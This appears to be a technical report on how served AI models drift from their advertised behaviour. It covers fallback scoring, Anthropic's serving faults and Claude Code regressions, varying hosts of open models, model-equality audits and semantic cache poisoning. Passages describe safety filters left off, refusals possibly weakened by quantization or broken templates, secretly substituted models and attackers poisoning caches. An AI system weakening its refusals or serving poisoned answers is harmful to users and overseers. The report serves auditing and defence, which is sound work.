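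Fallback through Inspect works only on Anthropic's API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and gives a warning, so a flagged question stays refused. The same happens in batch mode, which submits many requests for later processing. The same test instructions could therefore produce a blended score on Anthropic's API and a strict score on Amazon's service.

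### Scores for later versions

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after the launch and later re-released it with additional safeguards. The company Mercor had tested the original on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. The original scored 65.5 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for Opus 4.8, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After the re-release, Fable 5 scored 54.8 percent, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*.

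Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. The score for building and connecting systems fell by only two points, and the result on APEX-Agents, a separate test of office work, barely changed. A single average would have hidden this pattern, and readers of a leaderboard entry without a date would not know which Fable 5 was tested.

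Strict scoring can make such a change look much larger. Rentier Digital's blog post *Claude premium model skips coding requests* reports that Fable 5's debugging score on a benchmark called BridgeBench fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the re-release. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks in one programming language were switched to Opus partway through, and the testers gave all nine a zero. If the account is right, the score mostly measures how often the classifiers intervened.

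Reporting had improved by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives blended and strict scores together, along with the number of tasks that involved a fallback on two of the benchmarks. That is enough to calculate the Fable-only score:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Blended | Strict | Fable-only, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
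| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The three methods give similar scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but on SRE Bench the highest score is almost four times the lowest. The 41.8 percent score comes from the 67 tasks that did not trigger the classifiers, so it would be a poor estimate of how Fable 5.1 would have done on the other 195.

Artificial Analysis continued to publish blended scores. It tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback models and reported that they wrote about 4 percent of the output tokens. Its June figure was about twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because the June figure counted tasks, and a fallback model may write only a small part of a long task. The company also puts "Default Fallback" in the model's label, as in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, so people can see the setting when they compare scores.

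Between June and September, the company also changed some of the benchmarks in its index, and Fable 5's score fell from 64.9 to 62. Readers can compare scores for two versions directly only if the evaluator used the same benchmarks and treated flagged questions the same way.

Other leaderboards give less detail. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Opus 5.5, which also has classifiers that can refuse requests. The table has columns for effort, running time and output tokens, but none for refusals or fallbacks. Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent of the 122 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent, a difference of one task. One refusal, or one task completed by a fallback model, could have decided which ranked higher.

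## Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 and 2026

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging weights file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote in a comment that Willison (2024) republished. In August 2025, server faults did make Claude worse for some users.

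On September 17, 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described three separate faults. In April 2026, it published a second account, about three changes that had made Claude Code worse. In all six cases, users received answers from the model they had chosen, so an accurate model label would not have revealed the problem.

These were the faults of 2025:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
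|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix began September 4 and reached every platform by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Most likely token dropped | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

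Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimized code, and Anthropic aims for equally good answers from all three. The second and third faults occurred only on TPUs. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility of using three kinds of chip was worth the slower development, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

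### Short requests on long-context servers

A context window is the amount of text a model can read at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had set up separate servers for it. On August 5, a routing error began sending some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, which gave worse answers for reasons Anthropic doesn't explain.

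At first, the error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the way it spreads requests among servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the wrong servers received 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services were much less affected. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have missed the fault.

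Anthropic's routing was also "sticky." Once a server had handled a request, later requests in the same conversation would probably go to the same kind of server. Anthropic doesn't give its reason for this design, but a common reason for sticky routing is to reuse the prefix cache, because the server that handled the previous message may still hold the computation for the conversation so far. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing*, part of the documentation for its routing software, gives this reason.

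Sticky routing concentrated the harm on fewer people. Suppose 1,000 users each have a conversation of 20 messages, and 0.8 percent of the 20,000 messages, or 160, go to the wrong servers. If the errors fell at random, about 148 users would be affected, nearly all of them by a single message. If every conversation stayed on the servers where it started, only eight users would be affected, but all 20 answers to each of them would come from the wrong servers. Those eight could reasonably say that Claude had become much worse, while nearly everyone else saw no change.

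About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share of requests that were misrouted could have been much lower, because programmers can send many requests. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted, if each request had been routed independently.

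### Foreign characters and broken code

On August 25, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on some of the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimization meant to make the servers faster then sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and generated code might have an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic noticed part of the problem quickly. Willison (2025) quoted a late-August notice in which the company reported that Opus 4.1 had given some worse answers for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed an update to its serving software. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was apparently the same fault. But Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until September 2, five days after Anthropic repaired the Opus models.

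Anthropic then added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check should catch Thai in an English answer, but it is less likely to catch a missing bracket in a program, which looks like a mistake the model could have made by itself.

### How a server picks the next token

A model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's servers use top-p sampling. They rank the tokens from most to least likely, keep the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 percent, and ignore the rest.

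Suppose the text so far is "The printer is out of" and the vocabulary has only eight words:

| Next word | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| ink | 60% | A |
| paper | 25% | B |
| toner | 8% | C |
| order | 4% | B |
| stock | 1.5% | D |
| date | 1% | D |
| luck | 0.4% | A |
| bananas | 0.1% | C |

With a threshold of 99 percent, the server keeps the first six words and will never write "luck" or "bananas."

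Ranking every token in a model's vocabulary takes time because there are many thousands of them and Anthropic splits its models across dozens of chips, which must exchange data to produce the ranking. The servers saved time by looking only for the tokens near the top of the ranking. Finding the k largest numbers in a list is called a top-k operation, and an approximate version runs faster but occasionally makes small mistakes.

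Anthropic links to a 2022 method for doing this. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in two steps. It first splits the list into groups and takes the largest number from each, then sorts those numbers and returns the top k.

With the four groups in the table, the winners are "ink," "paper," "toner" and "stock." The true top four would include "order" instead of "stock," but "order" was in the same group as "paper," which was more likely. The mistake hardly matters, because "order" had only a 4 percent chance. The most likely word can't be lost in this way, because it always wins its group.

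On Anthropic's servers, this guarantee was broken by a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The approximate operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token. If it dropped "ink" here and kept the other three tokens, the server would choose "paper" 72 percent of the time, "toner" 23 percent and "stock" 4 percent. The sentence would still be fluent, so a reader might blame the model for the wrong word.

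### A repair that exposed another fault

Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when it found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the server should always pick the most likely one.

The cause was inconsistent rounding. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them run faster. Two steps that needed to identify the same token as most likely could therefore identify different ones. In decimal terms, for example, one step might compare probabilities of 0.304 and 0.301 and select the first token, while another rounds both to 0.30 and selects the second. Anthropic added a workaround.

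In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the rounding problem and took out the workaround, which seemed no longer needed. This exposed the fault in approximate top-k, which the workaround had been hiding and Anthropic hadn't known about.

The second fault was hard to study because it appeared only for certain models and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, so a user's result could depend on how many other requests were in the same batch. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

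Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the update there too as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and did more of the calculation at 32-bit precision. The corrected code can keep a slightly different set of tokens near the top-p threshold, so Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

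### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before it releases a change to its servers. Engineers also try the change, and the company releases it to a small group of users first. Yet the routing fault lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix. "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting," the company wrote in a passage that Willison quoted.

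One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a bad token breaks a line of code, the model may then fix it. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would record a success, though the user waited longer for it.

Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run. Suppose a model normally gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, but would get only 600 right on the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by 1.6 questions, too few to notice if the score often moves by ten. In the worst hour, the loss would have been 32 questions, but only a test that ran during that hour and sent its questions along the same route as users' requests would have shown it.

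Ordinary server monitoring doesn't help much with faults like these, because it looks for requests that fail or take too long and counts an answer containing a stray Thai word as a success. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on such failures, recommends comparing the answers themselves over time, for example by length and similarity to earlier answers. It estimates that such changes typically take between a day and several weeks to detect.

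The user reports were also confusing, because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different models and platforms. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

Engineers also often couldn't examine the bad answers they were trying to explain, because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its staff can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These rules protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude. More access would have sped up the investigation but weakened that protection, so better tests and voluntary reports seem preferable.

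Outsiders would have struggled to prove that anything had changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists routing errors like Anthropic's among the things that can alter a model's output while its name stays the same. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, a tester would have needed to send about 373 separate requests for a 95 percent chance of reaching the wrong servers at least once, and would then have had to recognize one slightly worse answer among hundreds.

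Large numbers of users could detect faults that a single tester could not. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

### What Anthropic changed in 2025

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working server from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which should help catch routing errors that don't appear on a separate test server. It planned tools to help engineers investigate user complaints without weakening the privacy rules.

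Some engineers also wanted more conventional software tests. Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ, noticed that Anthropic's published code for reproducing the compiler fault only printed results for a person to read. A unit test would automatically check that a small piece of code gives the right answer, such as whether top-k returns the largest number. His criticism is fair as far as the published code goes. A unit test takes little effort to run and can identify the faulty code, whereas a benchmark can only suggest a fault somewhere in the stack. But this fault depended on batch size and neighboring operations, so a simple unit test might have missed it.

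### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less intelligent. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On April 23, Anthropic acknowledged three causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The problems also affected Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

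On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff."

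Unlike the other two causes, this change worked as Anthropic intended. The company's tests had predicted some loss of quality, but it misjudged how much that loss would bother people.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a caching change that accidentally made Claude forget why it had done things. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation. If Claude decides not to edit a file because another program depends on it, it can see that reasoning when it continues the work later.

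A prefix cache saves the server from reprocessing the whole conversation on every turn, but unused entries eventually expire. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning at that point to save time and money. It meant to do this once and then let new reasoning accumulate as usual.

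A bug made Claude Code delete all but the most recent block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that started a new turn, so Claude could lose even its reasoning about its current task. It kept working with less and less record of its decisions. Users noticed that it repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools.

The bug also seems to have used up people's allowances faster. Each time Claude Code removed reasoning from earlier in the conversation, the text no longer matched the prefix cache, so the server had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits.

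The prefix cache itself worked correctly. But even the intended version of the change would have altered the model's context after a break, so trying to reduce the cost of caching can affect answers.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff using the product. It occurred only after an hour's break, which automated tests probably rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

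On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The same day, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a user's request. The new instruction was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anyone who evaluated Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days tested it with that instruction in place.

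The dates in Anthropic's account show how often the product changed while its name and model stayed the same:

| Dates in 2026 | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Medium effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium effort, with reasoning lost after a long break |
| April 7 to 9 | High effort, with reasoning lost after a long break |
| April 10 to 15 | High effort, with none of the three problems |
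| April 16 to 19 | High effort, with instructions to write less |
| From April 20 | High effort, with none of the three problems |

As in 2025, each problem affected different people at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of Claude Code. Quality tests on the model servers, such as those it had promised the previous September, might not have helped, because the servers were correctly answering requests that Claude Code had put together badly.

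Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually.

### The unknown effect on safety

Neither account includes a measurement of how these problems affected safety. Anthropic's normal checks in 2025 included safety evaluations, but the company doesn't report how the faulty servers scored on them. The 2026 account gives no safety results, and its one figure for lost quality, the 3 percent drop, comes from an unnamed evaluation. It is therefore unknown whether Claude refused fewer harmful requests, refused more harmless ones or behaved as safely as before.

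Some of this would be fairly easy to study. A tester with access to Opus 4.6 could compare its refusals at medium and high effort, then add the published instruction about length and repeat the test. Testing the effect of the lost reasoning would require longer conversations with a simulated break. The compiler fault would be the hardest to test, because it depended on conditions inside the server that customers can't control.

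Another fault disabled Anthropic's filters for biological weapons for eleven months, in about 133 million chats with contractors. The company disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

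## One open model served by many hosts

Anthropic could trace the faults in its own service because it controlled the servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't inspect the servers of the other companies (hosts) that sell access to the model.

Most customers need a host because the largest open models are expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, specifies at least 16 high-end chips for running the model with long prompts.

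Some customers use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which can send each request to a different host. A benchmark run through a gateway may therefore combine results from several hosts into a single score. Moonshot's instructions for testing Kimi K2 through OpenRouter include a setting that limits requests to one named host.

### Why the same weights behave differently

Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* (July 2026) attributes most quality problems in hosted models to the server's frontend, the software that prepares the model's input and processes its output, rather than to quantization, which people often blame. Baseten is a host that quantizes some models itself, so it has an interest in this view, but other companies' experience supports it.

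The frontend applies the chat template, which converts each conversation into the single continuous text that a model reads, with markers that show who wrote what. A small mistake in this step can confuse the model. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* describes how an empty field in an earlier message could end up in the prompt as the word "None," which the model might then start to discuss. Hosts may also add text on purpose. Baseten's *Tool Calling in Inference* explains that the company inserts its own instructions to make models use tools more reliably.

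The frontend also has to detect when a model calls a tool, such as a search engine. The model writes the call in a fixed format, and a program called a parser extracts it. If the parser rejects a call because its format varies slightly, it looks to the customer as if the model failed to act.

Hosts set different limits on how much a model can read and write. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested hosts of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on difficult academic questions. The hosts with the strictest output limits scored at most half as high as a reference copy, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

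Sampling settings also affect results. Moonshot AI traced many odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, to wrong settings, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot then fixed temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode in its own API. For the later Kimi K2.5, Fireworks used Moonshot's recommended values as defaults but let customers change them.

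Some differences are unavoidable because computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each small addition is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.01. The type of chip and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a server adds numbers. As with Anthropic's rounding fault, a tiny difference can change which token the server picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

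A test that requires identical answers would fail honest hosts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared different hosts' copies of two small models with copies they ran themselves, always taking the most likely token. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

### Model Equality Testing

A fairer test compares the whole range of answers from two copies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether a host's answers could plausibly have come from the same probability distribution as answers from the original weights.

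Their method collects several answers to each prompt from the host and from a reference copy. It then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and calculates a distance:

D = S(host, host) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(host, reference)

S is the average number of positions at which two answers match. If both copies have the same distribution, S should be about equal for two host answers, two reference answers, and one of each, so D should be close to zero. Suppose two host answers match at 30 positions on average, two reference answers at 20, and one of each at 22. D is then 30 + 20 − (2 × 22) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, a tester can pool the two sets of answers, repeatedly split them at random, and recalculate D each time. If the original D is larger than almost all the recalculated values, the copies probably differ.

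Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves. It had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent with about ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models from Meta. The prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages and, for the smaller models, also for code and general help. An endpoint counted as different only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version.

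Eleven endpoints differed, whereas chance alone would have produced fewer than one:

| Host | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Azure, DeepInfra and Together | 0 of 4 each |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

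A host's output distribution can differ from the original model's without being worse. When continuing a passage about a book of interviews with horror filmmakers, three answers from Perplexity all gave the same publisher and year, while answers from the original weights varied. A lower temperature would have this effect without any change to the weights. But some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Across hosts, distance from the original correlated moderately with the size of the gap in coding accuracy.

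### Audits for substituted models

A host could save money by secretly serving a smaller or more heavily quantized model than advertised. Cai and colleagues tested several ways for a customer to detect this. In earlier research, a program trained to recognize models by their writing style identified the right model about 98 percent of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained such programs to tell a quantized copy from its original, accuracy was about 50 percent, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name usually revealed its family but not its size or precision.

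Model Equality Testing rarely detected quantized copies of smaller models. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from its quantized copy.

Benchmarks often failed to detect quantization because it changed scores so little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU at its original precision and 77.8 percent when quantized. A customer who cares only about questions like those in MMLU loses almost nothing. But the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent on a set of harder mathematics problems, so a negligible loss for one model or task doesn't guarantee a negligible loss for another.

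Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, but many services don't provide them. Another option is a secure area of the chip that can prove which software and weights are running. In their test, this reduced the server's output by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead propose checking a small share of requests with cryptographic proofs, and report that this reduces output by less than 1 percent. Both methods seem to reduce output only slightly, but a customer can't use them unless the host cooperates.

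Newer audits have found that differences between hosts are common. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues, who work at a Tencent security lab, compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own API. They sent each of 12 short prompts 50 times and counted the answers. They measured the gap with a standard quantity called KL divergence:

KL = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often the official API gives answer i, and qᵢ is how often the host gives it. If the official API answers "yes" half the time and a host does so 80 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.19. The six hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, after a correction for chance. The official API, tested against itself, scored almost exactly zero.

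All six hosts therefore differed from DeepSeek on these prompts, but how much a host differed had little to do with its accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Wu and colleagues also stress that no one can identify the cause from the answers alone. It could be anything from different server software to a deliberate substitution.

A host with a small average gap can also have occasional large ones. In a separate test with longer texts, StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of any host, but also some of the largest individual deviations. Large deviations might matter most in long tasks, where one bad step can ruin the result. DigitalOcean, which had the largest deviations, passed 82.6 percent of the command-line tasks in the 25 percent with the least model output, but only 13.6 percent in the 25 percent with the most. However, longer tasks are probably harder whichever host runs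 the model, and DigitalOcean's disadvantage did not grow steadily with length.

### Moonshot's checks on Kimi K2

Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 for agents, which depend on tool calls. Many users complained that these calls were unreliable, so Moonshot published the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test that sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API.

It measures two things. Trigger similarity is how well the host and the official API agree on when to call a tool. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that have a valid form. Trigger similarity uses the F1 score, which here works out as

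F1 = 2 × calls in common / (host's calls + official API's calls)

Because the model's answers are partly random, even the official API did not fully agree with itself. Its average score in repeated runs was 84 percent for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, so Moonshot treats anything above 80 percent as acceptable. These are some of the results for that version from November 15, 2025:

| Host or software | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
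|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | at least 80% | 72.5% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Nebius had the lowest similarity. The F1 formula implies that it called a tool in only about 485 of the 1,274 cases where the official API did. K2 Thinking had the opposite problem at the host Chutes, where it called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API. An agent that uses tools too readily might send an email or change a file when it should only have answered a question.

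The results for vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models, help explain the scores of 72 to 76 percent. An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an earlier attempt to run the same test, in which only 218 tool calls succeeded. It identifies three faults:

- For security reasons, vLLM discarded a setting that it didn't recognize. The prompt then lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
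- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data format, and the chat template printed the resulting code in the prompt.
- The parser rejected tool calls whose identifying labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format.

After Moonshot corrected its template, 1,007 calls succeeded, and the model called tools at about the right times. But 318 calls were still invalid. Sometimes the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool in a call, but vLLM had no equivalent.

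Moonshot's perfect schema score is thus partly due to its serving software. Hosts that scored close to vLLM may have had undamaged copies of the weights but no Enforcer. The test was still useful to their customers, who received the invalid tool calls, but it was weak evidence that a host had tampered with the model. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, though it has published half of the test requests so that others can check its results.

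Several hosts changed their software. Groq staff announced in the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* that failed calls would now return an error, so customers could retry them, and that Groq was developing a system to enforce the correct format. While preparing Kimi K2.5, Fireworks found that the model occasionally stopped mid-reasoning without making its tool call. Fireworks blocked the stop signal during reasoning, as Moonshot's API apparently already did. It also fixed an overload fault that returned empty answers marked as successful, which a benchmark could easily have scored as wrong. Fireworks reports that its service then matched the official API on Moonshot's tests.

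Moonshot released a broader test with Kimi K2.6 after finding that differences between its own API and other hosts were "widespread." The new version checks sampling settings, image handling, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot now also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find problems before launch. Baseten used the test while preparing to serve Kimi K3 and ran it again later to check that its speed improvements had not reduced accuracy.

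### Comparisons of gpt-oss hosts

Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, also varied by host. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) reported results from Artificial Analysis on a mathematics competition. Most hosts had a median score of 93.3 percent, but Amazon scored 83.3 percent, Microsoft's Azure 80.0 percent, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, 36.7 percent.

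Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort. Every request ran at medium effort, even when the customer had asked for high. Microsoft corrected this, and by August 20 Azure had also reached 93.3 percent. OpenAI published a compatibility test to help hosts find such errors.

A year later, Artificial Analysis began comparing hosts regularly on tool calls, academic questions and long documents. It runs its own copy of each model as a reference. For gpt-oss-120b, the reference scored 37 percent on the tool-call test, while some hosts scored 22 percent. Some hosts also produced far less reasoning than others at the same effort setting.

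Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives later results for 15 hosts. Ten scored between 97 and 104 percent of the reference. The two lowest scores were Together's, at 81 percent, and Google Vertex's, at 78 percent. Amazon, one of the weaker hosts in 2025, had the highest score. The 2025 tests were different, so the figures don't measure Amazon's improvement, but they are a reason not to rely on an old ranking.

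### Whether safety changes too

Like the router studies, most of these comparisons measure only how well a model performs tasks. Neither Moonshot's checks nor Artificial Analysis's index tests refusals.

If the original model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests and a quantized copy refused 90, the copy would comply five times as often but might do as well as the original on all of these tests. Conversely, a host with a broken parser could fail half of its customers' tasks while its copy refused exactly the same requests as the original.

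Several of the changes that hosts make could affect refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse within conversations that use the correct template, so a malformed prompt might make refusals less likely. It might also leave the model unable to give useful help with anything, harmful or not. Quantization could weaken refusals too. Baseten quantized DeepSeek V3.1 using sample data that resembled agents' work, to preserve tool use. A host that wanted to preserve refusals would presumably need to include examples of those as well.

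Hosts can also compress the cache of intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes, and the recommended setup sometimes includes this compression. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the company's reference copies of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash store this cache as 8-bit numbers. Moonshot uses long mathematics answers to check for cache faults and damage from quantization, because short tests can miss them. For the same reason, a safety test of a compressed cache should include long conversations as well as single harmful questions.

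Some evidence is more relevant to safety. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which claim to provide well-known models. It applied Model Equality Testing to their answers to two collections of harmful prompts and to mathematics and science questions. The test can show that a service's answers differ from the official model's, but not that they are more dangerous. Two models that refused every request in different words could still fail it.

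Nils Durner reports on a personal blog that results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b on security evaluations sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more between two setups. The setups used different chips and software, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, a gap that large could change the conclusion of a safety test.

Auditors could measure refusals directly without sending hosts many more requests than they already do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 98 to 95 percent, a tester would need to send about 585 harmful prompts to the host and the same number to a reference copy of the model. Moonshot already sends each host 4,000 requests to test tool calls.

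## Caches that return the wrong answer

A semantic cache can send customers wrong answers even when the model behind it is well tested and unchanged. These caches make some mistakes in ordinary use, and researchers have shown that an attacker can also cause such mistakes.

### How a cache decides that two questions match

A semantic cache compares questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, looks for a match in two rounds. It first finds the few stored questions whose embeddings are most similar to the new question's. A second, more accurate model then scores each of these against the new question. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, the user gets the stored answer to the best-scoring question.

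The semantic caches on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's cloud services work in much the same way but use a single model for both rounds of comparison.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The computer calculates a · b by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The vectors' lengths are |a| and |b|. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1.

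Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the printer company's cache holds the question "Can I return an ink cartridge if I have not opened it?" with the answer "Yes," and its vector is (3, 6, 6). Two more customers then write in:

| New question | Vector | Similarity to the stored question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
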